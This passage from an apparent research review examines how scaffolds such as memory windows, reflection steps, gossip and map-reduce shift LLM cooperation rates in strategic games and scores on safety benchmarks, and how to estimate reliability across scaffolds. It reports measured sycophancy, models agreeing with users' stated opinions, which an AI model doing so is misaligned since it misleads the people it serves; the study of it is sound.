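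Rahmani and colleagues also report that weaker models gained more from the information. If so, a scaffold that supplies it would make the models look more alike. The pattern is probably real, but their analysis exaggerates it because they compare each model's gain with its win rate without the information, which they also subtract to calculate the gain. A model that was unlucky without the information will seem weaker than it is and will seem to gain more than it did. Models that already win most of their matches also have little room to gain.

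### Six models and four scaffolds outside games

None of these experiments shows whether changing the whole scaffold affects different models in the same way, because that requires a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold. The two large crossed studies described next did not use games, so they can show how scaffolds affect comparisons between models but not how often models cooperate.

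Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, whether models refuse the right requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each model answered in four configurations:

- Direct: a single call to the model.
- ReAct: a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
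- Critic: a reflection step in which the same model, under a different prompt, criticises the draft and may prompt one revision.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers them in separate calls and combines the results.

The share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The table gives the rates for five of the models, calculated from their direct rates and the published changes. It omits Gemini 3 Pro, which has no usable sycophancy results.

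| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

Opus leads in every column, but Llama moves from last place with direct calls to second with map-reduce. Llama's rate hardly changes. It rises in the ranking because the other models get worse, and Opus's lead over Llama shrinks from 18.2 points to 1.8.

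The critic column is more surprising because it shows that a scaffold can change whether one model looks safer than another even when it makes no practical difference on average. Gringras found the critic equivalent to direct calls on average, within a margin of 2 points set in advance, but it lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 3.9 points and raised Llama's by 3.8. GPT-5.2 leads Llama by 6.4 points without the critic and trails it by 1.3 with it. The 1.3-point gap could easily be chance, but the loss of GPT-5.2's lead is a large enough change that chance is an unlikely explanation.

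Gringras used Opus to build the evaluation software, which could have favoured Opus. When he left Opus out, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points, and scaffold effects still differed significantly between the remaining models.

### A small average effect and large opposite ones

Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variation in results to the scaffold and 15.1% to the benchmark. The scaffold's small share does not necessarily mean that the choice of scaffold hardly matters.

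The 0.5% is small partly because it is a share of the total variance across individual answers, each scored 1 if safe and 0 if not. About 73.7% of all answers were safe, so the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance between the average rates of the four configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) is about 0.0009. This is roughly 0.4% of the single-answer variance, close to the published share.

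Most of the variance is between individual answers. If map-reduce had lowered the safety rate by 20 points and the other scaffolds had changed nothing, the scaffold would still have accounted for less than 4% of the variance. A share of 0.5% is compatible with a 7.3-point drop, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions sent through map-reduce.

The benchmark's 15.1% is also the wrong comparison for ranking models. It mainly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which do not by themselves favour any model when all models take the same benchmarks. The relevant quantity for a ranking is how the scaffold's effect differs between models, which neither percentage measures.

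Large effects can also cancel out. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce raised the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion by only 0.4 points on average, a change that was not statistically significant. But Opus's rate fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. Each change is the sum of the scaffold main effect and the model's own departure from it:

- Opus: 0.4 − 17.2 = −16.8
- Llama: 0.4 + 18.4 = +18.8

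The models' departures from the main effect always average zero, because the main effect is itself an average. A main effect near zero therefore doesn't indicate how large the departures are. Five models had usable data here, and the changes in the other three must average roughly zero for the overall figure to be 0.4.

Chance is unlikely to explain either change. With 500 questions per model, sampling error would rarely shift a rate by more than about 6 points. Opus and Llama moved apart by 35.6 points in total. That is nearly as large as the gap between the most and least sycophantic models with direct calls, which resisted the user 11% and 49% of the time.

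The sycophancy benchmark comes closest of the four to measuring a strategic disposition. Its questions ask for opinions, so a model's score depends more on whether it agrees with the user than on what it knows. The result is therefore a better warning for studies of cooperation than a change in accuracy would be. It is only a warning, though, because map-reduce usually removes the answer options when it splits up a question, and that change in format may cause part of the effect.

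### Up to 28 points on GAIA

The second crossed design, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), measured ability. It ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. A second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, using the same model for all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

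The largest difference between scaffolds on the same model was 28 points. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 got 84% right with the planner, actor and rater but 56% with ReAct. The 28-point difference excludes attempts affected by a software fault at Anthropic's end, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers. Excluding them is reasonable but may also remove some of the harder questions, since the fault arose when the model was fetching web pages.

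With ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus by about 13 points on the harder tasks. With the planner, actor and rater, Gemini scores about 75%, and which model leads depends on how the faulty attempts are counted. Opus leads by about 9 points if they are left out and trails by about 5 if they count as wrong.

Opus's 28-point difference could reflect the tools as well as the loop, because the ReAct scaffold differed from the other two in both. It had a full web browser where they had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Starace acknowledges this and recommends comparing the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools. Opus did about equally well in those two, so the 28-point difference could come largely from the tools.

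The structure of the scaffold mattered for other models. On the harder tasks, Gemini got 86% right when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater, using the same tools. On the easier tasks, planning first gave GPT-5.5 its best result (84.9%) and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 its worst (22.6%, 23 points below its best). The effects differed significantly between models but did not shrink consistently as capability rose, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to their scaffolds.

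### Comparisons that found little difference

GPT-5.5's GAIA scores varied between scaffolds by only 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. Even these figures may overstate the scaffolds' effect, because Starace subtracts the lowest of three scores from the highest, which can never give a negative result. If the attempts were independent, the highest and lowest scores of three equally good scaffolds would differ by about 4 or 5 points through luck alone. The results are therefore little evidence of any scaffold effect on GPT-5.5, although a real effect of a few points would be hard to detect.

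A simpler explanation for ReAct's small effect in Gringras's study is that in about three quarters of runs it amounted to a single call with a longer prompt. The scaffold called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with usable records. The result is therefore weak evidence about ReAct's effect on tasks in which the model uses its tools at every step.

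Scores can also shift while rankings stay the same. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. This is compatible with the reversals above if the models in the study differ widely in ability, since a 10-point interaction can reverse a 5-point gap but not a 40-point one. Similarly, in Gringras's table, Opus stays first while the four models below it change places.

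Unequal effort in tuning scaffolds can also distort comparisons between models. According to Starace, METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. METR treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do. That is sensible for ability, since a better scaffold can only reveal more of it. Measures of disposition can't be treated as lower bounds, because a different scaffold could raise or lower a cooperation rate of 40%.

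### Crossed designs in strategic games

Crossed designs exist for strategic games, at least for single components. Liu and colleagues varied the memory window and Zúñiga Bolívar varied the strategy prompt, and both changes affected how the models ranked. Rahmani and colleagues crossed five models with three levels of information about the opponent, but they measured wins, not cooperation.

Concordia has the opposite gap, with 25 complete scaffolds but only one model. Its results don't show whether a scaffold suits Gemma 2 in particular or would help any model. For instance, a prompt that compensates for a small model's tendency to lose track of its goals might be useless or harmful to a stronger one.

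Smith and colleagues have released the code for the individual entries and the scenarios, so other researchers could run the same scaffolds with different models. If they recorded each cooperative choice as well as the final score, they could check whether a model that cooperates more than other models in one team's scaffold also does so in the others.

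## Finding out why the behaviour changed

When cooperation falls under a new scaffold, there are at least five possible explanations. The scaffold may have changed the game by altering what the players know or which strategies they can follow. It may have changed the instructions, so that the model pursued a different goal. It may have helped or hindered the model's calculations, or chosen the move in the model's place. Or the model may have played as before while the measurement went wrong. These explanations lead to different conclusions about the model, and several can be true at once.

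| Explanation | Sign to look for | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The game changed | Play moves in the direction that the incentives now favour | Filler text of equal length, an altered history, or the same text with the incentive removed |
| The instructions changed | Play moves although both prompts describe the same payoffs, information and moves | Several wordings of the same rules |
| The model calculated better or worse | Its answers to factual questions about the game change too | A comprehension test and a placebo reflection call |
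| The scaffold chose | Different models make nearly identical moves | A log of which component fixed each action |
| The measurement broke | Empty replies, or results that reverse when the labels do | Comparing raw replies with the record, and swapping the labels |

The filler, the placebo call, the comprehension test and the component log are proposals, not standard practice in this field. The log and the raw replies are a sensible place to start, because checking them takes almost no effort once researchers have saved them, and a fault there can be mistaken for any of the other explanations.

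### How memory can change the game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who care only about their own points can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect permanently, as long as the chance of another round is at least 0.5. The threat is credible because once both players defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. But the threat works only if the players can see what happened in earlier rounds.

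If both memory windows are set to zero, neither player's move can affect what the other does later, so each round is played like a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection in every round is the only equilibrium, even if another round is almost certain. The same preferences can therefore produce steady cooperation in one scaffold and steady defection in the other.

A window of one round is enough to restore cooperation if it shows both players' moves. Each player can cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and defect otherwise, so any lapse leads to permanent defection. Longer windows allow more complicated rules, but players can still follow this one by ignoring the older rounds. A change in the game can therefore explain Llama-3.3-70B's jump from 2.9% to 100% in the public goods game when Liu and colleagues lengthened its window from zero rounds to one. It can't by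 itself explain the falls between two rounds and eighty, because the equilibrium that supports cooperation at two rounds still exists at eighty.

The prediction for players without memory has an exception, because a player who can't see the past may believe that its partner can and will retaliate. With a 99% chance of another round, cooperating throughout against such a partner earns an expected 300 points, and defecting throughout earns 104. If the partner might instead be a constant defector, cooperating is the better of these two plans if the chance of a retaliating partner is at least about one in three.

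This cooperation makes sense if the player believes its partner remembers past moves, but the pair is not at equilibrium, because a partner who knew the player had no memory could defect every round without consequences. In self-play the belief is false, since the copy has no memory either. This belief might explain why Mistral-7B cooperated 81.7% of the time without memory in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, but a simple habit of cooperating would explain it just as well. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by running the memoryless player twice, telling it once that its partner sees past moves and once that its partner does not.

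Adding memory also makes the prompt longer, which could itself affect cooperation. To test this, researchers could replace the history with an equally long record of a match between two strangers, in the same format, and tell the model whose match it was. If cooperation changes as much with the strangers' record as with the real one, the information about the partner is not responsible. Liu and colleagues used the complementary control, altered histories that keep the length and change the content.

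### Gossip that makes cooperation pay

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large shift in behaviour caused mainly by a change in the game. Nine copies of a model play a donation game in which a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. Agents alternate between the two roles, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. In the paper's scaffold, ALIGN, the recipient also publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent can read these messages before its next decision.

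Without gossip, the donor's choice can't affect how anyone treats it later, and defection is the only equilibrium for the same reason as in the game without memory. With gossip, donors can refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation. An agent that keeps giving then pays 1, receives 5, pays 1, and so on. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, this is worth

(5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²)

A defector who never receives anything again gets 0, so giving is worthwhile when γ is at least 0.2, and the default was 0.99. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory permits cooperation here but does not predict it.

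The prompt told every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, so all the conditions specify the same preferences. The table gives cooperation rates over five runs. In the fixed-length column, the prompt stated that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, which again makes defection the only equilibrium.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, fixed length | Gossip, no reflection |
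|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

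OpenAI's o4-mini never cooperated without gossip and almost always did with it. Someone who saw only one condition would describe it as thoroughly selfish or thoroughly cooperative.

Gossip also adds text to the prompt, including a notice that the recipient's message will be visible to all future agents, which might itself encourage cooperation. The conditions with γ = 0.1 and with a fixed length test this by keeping the gossip but removing the incentive to cooperate. o4-mini's cooperation fell to 1% and 2%, so the text alone can't explain its 98% cooperation rate. At γ = 0.5, above the threshold of 0.2, it cooperated 97% of the time.

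Lowering γ is the cleaner of the two tests because the fixed-length prompt also advised the agents to use backward induction. This means reasoning from the last round to the first, which in this game leads to defection. Zhu and colleagues reran the games without such hints only in the version with no fixed end, where o4-mini still cooperated 100% of the time.

GPT-4o mini needs a different explanation. Gossip raised its cooperation from 36% to 99%, but removing the incentive left cooperation at 96% or above, so the model was probably responding to the text about reputation and praise rather than to the change in payoffs. Two models can shift in the same direction under the same scaffold for different reasons, and a reader could not tell this from a table with only the first two columns.

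Hardly any group cooperated at close to Qwen's average rate of 69%. The five runs differ so much that some groups must have cooperated almost always and others almost never. Since both outcomes are equilibria, early moves may determine which one a group reaches.

o4-mini's responsiveness to incentives did not extend to every game. In a market game, sellers earn 1 point more from low quality than from high quality whatever the buyer does, so without reviews a self-interested seller should choose low quality. o4-mini chose high quality 82% of the time without reviews and 83% with them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives than chat models. The donation game supports this for o4-mini and for DeepSeek with thinking on, but the market result counts against treating it as a general property of o4-mini.

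### Different wording for the same incentives

Researchers can check whether a new scaffold changed the instructions instead of the game by writing down the game that each prompt describes. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two descriptions payoff-equivalent if renaming the moves turns one into the other without changing any payoffs. If a model plays differently under payoff-equivalent prompts that also give the same information, the wording caused the difference.

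Their example comes from a 2024 experiment by Lorè and Heydari, which presented the same games either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 single-round prisoner's dilemmas between business partners and in about 296 of 300 between friends. For GPT-3.5, the figures were about 26 and 97. These counts are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts. The models are also several generations old now. The result is useful mainly for showing how much a change of story could affect the way these models played.

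A smaller wording change had a similar effect in ALIGN. In one variant, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a written message. o4-mini cooperated 20% of the time when the signals were unexplained, and 99% when the prompt told all agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. The payoffs and available signals were the same in both cases. The explanation worked by telling each agent how the others would interpret a signal. In a game with several equilibria, this can determine which one the players reach without changing the set of equilibria.

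Models also differ in how much wording affects them. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested three descriptions of a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. When its number was 3 or lower, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 59% of the time under the original narrative, 59% under a formal description and 58% under a bare list of payoffs. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8%, 67% and 65% of the time, respectively.

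With about 100 such decisions in each condition, chance can't explain GPT-4o mini's shift, but it is less clear which words caused it. The two rewritten versions dropped the word "bluff" and added a display of the range of legal claims each round, which may have drawn attention to the room for bluffing. Testing several wordings shows that the instructions matter, but finding the responsible phrase requires changing one phrase at a time.

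### Testing what the model worked out

If a scaffold affects a model's calculations, it should also change the model's answers to factual questions about the game. A comprehension test could ask what each player earns if only one defects, what the partner did last round, and which plan earns more against a partner who retaliates forever. Researchers should ask these questions under both scaffolds, using a separate copy of each conversation so that the answers do not become part of the scaffold during the match. If the scores are equally high but play differs, miscalculation is a less likely explanation, although a model can answer each question correctly and still fail to combine the answers during play.

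A second game can also test comprehension. In Lorè and Heydari's business version, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 9% of prisoner's dilemmas, close to equilibrium play. But it cooperated in only 19% of runs of Prisoner's Delight, a game in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. Its defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore poor evidence that it understood the payoffs. In the same business version, GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of prisoner's dilemmas and 100% of Prisoner's Delight runs, as a player following the payoffs would.

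o4-mini's preference for high quality in the market game is another result that a comprehension test could clarify. It may have misread the payoff table, or it may have understood it and chosen the less profitable product anyway. The cooperation rate alone can't distinguish these.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence about its calculations. When γ was 0.5, DeepSeek with thinking on estimated that continued cooperation was worth about 2 points, the value given by the formula above. But this is one published example, and a correct calculation in the text does not prove that it determined the move.

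The last column of the ALIGN table gives the results after Zhu and colleagues removed the reflection step. o4-mini and both versions of DeepSeek hardly changed. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 defected in every round of every run, while Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 60% to 98%. Gemini had cooperated less than Kimi-K2 with reflection, but cooperated more without it. Cooperation fell by about 12 points on average across the eight models, but that average describes none of them well. Gemini's rise could be chance, since there were only five runs per condition and its runs were very uneven, but Kimi-K2's collapse is so large and consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation.

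Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoners can do without reflection while weaker models need it. The four chat models do not fit this account, since all of them cooperated at least 98% of the time without reflection. Removing the reflection module also took away both a chance to think and the agents' stored reflections, so they acted only on the current observation and the public messages. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 may have needed the thinking, the stored reflections or both.

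To find out why reflection changes play, researchers could run a control that replaces each reflection call with a placebo of about the same length. Before the scaffold asks for the move, the placebo would ask for something that involves no evaluation, such as restating the rules. If the placebo changes play as much as real reflection does, the cause is probably the extra text or the repeated question. Li and Shirado's reflection experiment with GPT-4o had no such control. To test whether the stored notes affect play, researchers could keep the reflection call but delete its output before the next round.

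### Recording which component chose

Some scaffolds override the model openly, for example by playing tit-for-tat in code. More often, the model makes some of the decisions and a tool, a safety rule or a parser makes the rest. To show which component determined each move, a log would have to record the model's first answer, any revision, the parser's reading of the final text, any rule that replaced that reading, and the action sent to the game. The component that determined the action is the last one that changed it, or the model if none did.

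Such a log can bound how much of a shift comes from the model. Suppose a model cooperated in 85 of 100 rounds under the old scaffold and 60 of 100 under the new one, but the new log contains 20 empty replies that the parser recorded as "defect". Without those defaults, the model's cooperation rate under the new scaffold would have been between 60%, if it had defected in all 20 rounds, and 80%, if it had cooperated in all of them. The defaults can therefore explain at most 20 points of the 25-point drop, and something else must account for the rest.

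Dropping the 20 empty replies would give a rate of 60 out of 80, or 75%. That estimate is fair only if the empty replies occur at random. A model that runs out of space while deciding whether to retaliate is more likely to return an empty reply after a defection than after cooperation, so the remaining replies would overrepresent easy decisions. Fixing the cause of the empty replies and rerunning the match is safer than correcting the rate afterwards.

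A default move is partly a feature of the scaffold's design and partly a measurement fault. When the default is to defect, the system does defect, and its opponent sees the defection and can respond to it, so a claim about the system may still be true. Researchers make an error if they count the defection as the model's decision.

### When the measurement is wrong

Pechon-Elkins and Chun made this mistake in a study of seven models and later corrected it. They collected 1,855 matches across four games and a sealed-bid auction, limiting replies to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the parser recorded these empty replies as defections, which accounted for 78% of Kimi K2 Thinking's moves.

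The first release of the study attributed "strategic defection timing" to Kimi K2. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn that description because most of the defections were defaults. Empty replies were counted as defections, so a model that cooperated in 90% of the rounds it answered would have a recorded cooperation rate of only 20% if 78% of its replies were empty. Among valid replies from all seven models, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. In the uncorrected record, it had declined to 76%, largely because of Kimi K2's defaults.

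The limit on reply length is part of the scaffold, so it can affect comparisons between scaffolds. If researchers ask for longer reasoning but keep the same limit, more replies will be cut off. If cut-off replies are counted as "defect" by default, reasoning will seem to make the model less cooperative even if every completed decision is unchanged.

Defaults can also make a model look better. In the auction, the parser replaced unusable replies with half of the bidder's private valuation, which is also the equilibrium bid. It did this for 88.8% of Kimi K2's bids, so a model that had mostly failed to answer appeared to bid almost perfectly.

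The benchmark can be wrong even when the record of moves is right. For Strategic Claim, the first release reported an equilibrium in which players holding 3 or lower bluff 34% of the time, but the calculation used different payoffs from those in the program. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report that, in equilibrium under the program's payoffs, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, so the correct rate is two thirds. The recorded rate had drifted to 34.4% by the last two rounds, which the first release interpreted as convergence to equilibrium. Much of the drift came from default moves, which were never bluffs. Two unrelated errors had produced an almost exact match, so close agreement with a prediction doesn't guarantee that either number is right.

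The first release also used the wrong standard for the prisoner's dilemma. It compared play with constant defection, which is the equilibrium when the players know how long the match will last. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt left this out, so conditional cooperation could also be an equilibrium if the players thought another round likely enough. A study that scored cooperation as a departure from equilibrium would judge the models by information they did not have.

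The wording test at first wrongly gave a bluffing rate of zero for both models under both rewritten prompts, because the analysis read a field that those prompts did not save and treated the missing data as zeros. The corrected results reversed the conclusion that rewording eliminates bluffing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have not yet released the program that calculates the equilibrium, but they have published the transcripts and marked which moves are valid, so others can check the corrections.

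A score can also be recorded accurately but measure something other than what its name suggests. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the variation between models' personality scores to a bias in how the models answer. They extended their test to risk preference, using questionnaires and choices between gambles. Across 29 measures, the share of reversed items almost completely predicted how consistent the answers seemed (a correlation of −0.95). With few or no reversed items, consistency was high enough that a psychologist would normally take it as evidence of a real trait, but it fell to around zero when about half the items were reversed. The bias was also stronger for risk preference than for personality.

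The same method can separate cooperation from a preference for a label. Researchers run each scaffold twice, once with "cooperate" as option A and once with it as option B. The average of the two cooperation rates estimates cooperation, and half the difference estimates the effect of the label. If the old scaffold gives rates of 80% and 40%, and the new one gives 95% and 25%, cooperation averages 60% in both, but the label effect has grown from 20 points to 35. Researchers who always made "cooperate" option A would wrongly report a 15-point rise in cooperation.

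Meyer and colleagues did not test strategic games, so the size of label bias in them is unknown. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's pattern of play persisted after relabelling, which suggests that label bias does not dominate every game. But a scaffold can introduce the bias if it changes the answer format, as map-reduce usually did in Gringras's study by dropping the answer options altogether.

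### Why self-play changes both players

In self-play, a new scaffold changes both the player and its opponent. If one copy becomes slightly less likely to cooperate, the other encounters more defections and responds to them, and the first copy responds in turn. The final cooperation rate therefore reflects both the scaffold's initial effect and the copies' responses to each other.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a player's cooperation rate is *a* + 0.8*q*, where *q* is its partner's rate and *a* is its willingness to cooperate regardless of the partner. When two copies of this player play each other, their rates settle at the same value *x*, so *x* = *a* + 0.8*x*, which gives *x* = 5*a*. With *a* = 0.18, they cooperate 90% of the time. If the new scaffold lowers *a* by 5 points to 0.13, their cooperation rate falls by 25 points to 65%. Against a script that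 always cooperates, the same player's rate would fall by only 5 points, from 98% to 93%.

Pairing the new system with the old one does not solve the problem, because the old system still adapts to its partner. In this example, the new system would cooperate about 76% of the time and the old one about 79%. The old system's rate would fall by 11 points even though the system has not changed, and the gap between the two rates would be smaller than the change in *a*. Liu and colleagues used mixed pairs to separate a player's own memory from its partner's, and such pairs are still better than self-play alone.

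Fixed opponents remove this feedback to different degrees. A script with a set sequence of moves plays the same way against both scaffolds, so any difference in play must come from the player's side or from chance. Researchers know exactly how tit-for-tat responds, but its moves depend on the player's, so small differences can still build up. The most informative set would include a constant cooperator to test whether the player exploits cooperation, a constant defector to test whether it retaliates, and tit-for-tat to test whether it can restore cooperation. The prompt should also describe the opponent the same way under both scaffolds, because a player that expects a learner may play differently from one that expects a script.

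Zhu and colleagues included one such opponent, a "greedy" agent that always defects and never sends messages. The other agents cooperated with it less and less as reports of its defections spread. This is evidence that they use the gossip to decide whom to help. The high cooperation rates among identical copies can't establish this, because copies that always gave would reach the same rates without reading any messages.

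A parser fault can accidentally turn one model into a fixed opponent, which can distort the apparent dispositions of models whose own replies were all valid. In the audit by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, models that had stopped answering kept playing default moves against everyone else. Wins against them inflated the other models' ratings in Strategic Claim by 43 to 176 points, and their automatic defections lowered the other models' ratings in the prisoner's dilemma by 116 to 144 points.

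## Sampling scaffolds and calculating reliability

Researchers can use a controlled comparison to explain why a model plays differently in two scaffolds, but not to show how it would play in scaffolds nobody has tried. A claim about a universe of scaffolds usually covers many untested ones, so researchers who test only a few have to estimate how much their result depends on which ones they picked.

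### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had the same problem with words. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs by timing a thousand readers on ten nouns and ten verbs. With that many readers, the average times for those twenty words will be precise. But if the ten nouns happen to be easy ones, a different ten might reverse the result. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised his colleagues for analysing such data as if the chosen words were the only ones of interest, and then drawing conclusions about language in general. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

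A large sample of one thing can make it easy to overlook a small sample of another. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, discusses an experiment by Block and colleagues in which more than 250,000 people received emails from senders whose names were associated with a Black or White identity. People were less likely to answer senders with Black-associated names. But the experiment used only ten names, so it contains much less information about names in general than the number of recipients suggests. Block and colleagues repeated their analysis with each name left out in turn. Mitterer recommends a statistical model that directly accounts for variation between names.

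*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which two common tests, in extreme cases, produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A test meant to produce false positives 5% of the time would then produce them at least half the time.

In a study of strategic play, the scaffolds correspond to the words and the matches to the readers. Suppose two models cooperate equally often on average over a universe of scaffolds, but the gap between them varies from scaffold to scaffold with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher picks one scaffold and runs enough matches to measure the gap with a standard error of 2 points. The usual test counts a gap of about 4 points or more as significant, and the researcher has a 70% chance of finding one. The gap is probably real for that scaffold, but it would be a mistake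 to report it as a difference between the models in general. Running four times as many matches makes this mistake more likely, because the standard error falls to 1 point and the chance of a significant gap rises to about 85%.

Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's criticism to most of psychology in *The Generalizability Crisis*, arguing that researchers state conclusions far broader than their statistical models support. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein, who had already written during an earlier crisis in social psychology that even a replicable result was unlikely to hold if the stimuli changed slightly.

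Some of Clark's critics thought he had overstated the problem. In seminar slides on the debate, Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters often match their words carefully or use the same words in every condition, and that this removes much of the bias. The equivalent here is to run every model in the same scaffolds, so that a scaffold that encourages unusual cooperation raises every model's score. This is worth doing, but it removes only the scaffold main effect. The model-by-scaffold interaction remains, and in several of the memory and reflection experiments it was about as large as the main effect.

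Another partial remedy is to run one analysis across matches and another across scaffolds. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* considers the same approach for people and stimuli in brain imaging. Separate analyses are better than ignoring the stimuli, but keeping false positives at the intended rate requires a single statistical model that includes both sources of variation.

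### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed such a method, called generalizability theory, for educational and psychological tests and published a full account in 1972. The method divides the variation in scores by source and uses the results to predict how reliable a different design would be. The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which here is the model. The conditions that vary, such as scaffolds, games and opponents, are called facets.

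A facet can be random or fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats tasks and raters as random facets because they represent larger universes of tasks and raters. It treats the two types of task as a fixed facet because every version of the test includes both. Scaffolds are a random facet if the claim extends to untested scaffolds. If the claim covers only four scaffolds and researchers test all four, scaffolds are a fixed facet and the choice of scaffolds adds no error.

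For ranking models, the generalizability coefficient is

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *I*/*s* + *R*/(*s* × *t*))

*M* is the variance between models' true averages over the universe, *I* is the variance of the model-by-scaffold interaction, and *R* is the residual variance, which includes luck within matches. Every model runs in the same *s* scaffolds and completes *t* tasks, or matches, in each.

Suppose that *M* and *I* are both 100 and *R* is 400. One scaffold with 20 matches gives a reliability of 100/(100 + 100 + 20), or 0.45. Raising the number of matches to 2,000 increases it only to 0.50, because *I* is divided by *s* but not by *t*. Spreading the original 20 matches evenly over five scaffolds gives 100/(100 + 20 + 20), or 0.71. With unlimited matches, the formula reduces to *M*/(*M* + *I*/*s*), so the maximum reliability rises only if scaffolds are added.

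*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same limit for benchmarks in which language models act as judges. Judges take the place of scaffolds, and adding test items does not reduce the error caused by particular judges favouring particular systems.

Hardy and colleagues' version of the formula adds a term for the model-by-task interaction, divided by the number of tasks. In a study of play, this interaction occurs when a model is unusually cooperative in one game, as GPT-OSS-120B was in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Adding different games reduces this term, but repeating the same game doesn't.

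The formula omits the scaffold main effect because an equal shift for every model does not change their ranking. This holds only if every model runs in the same scaffolds. If one team tests model A in a scaffold that lowers cooperation by 20 points and another team tests model B in a different scaffold, the 20 points become part of the apparent difference between A and B.

Absolute claims, such as "this model cooperates at least 60% of the time", are different because a 20-point shift can make them false. Their reliability therefore has to count *S*, the variance of the scaffold main effects, as error:

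absolute reliability = *M* / (*M* + (*S* + *I*)/*s* + *R*/(*s* × *t*))

If the claim also covers new games, the formula needs terms to account for some games eliciting more cooperation than others from every model. Absolute reliability is never higher than ranking reliability and can be much lower.

### Reliability on 22 agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied this theory to 22 benchmarks that test whether AI agents can complete tasks such as fixing software or searching the web. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent results, and the reliability figures for individual benchmarks come from these nine. The other 13 came from a smaller collection, the Harbor Index. All 22 test ability, so the figures don't show how reliably anyone can rank models by cooperation.

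On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Both ranges come from the same runs. They differ because the fit between model and scaffold counts as error only when ranking models.

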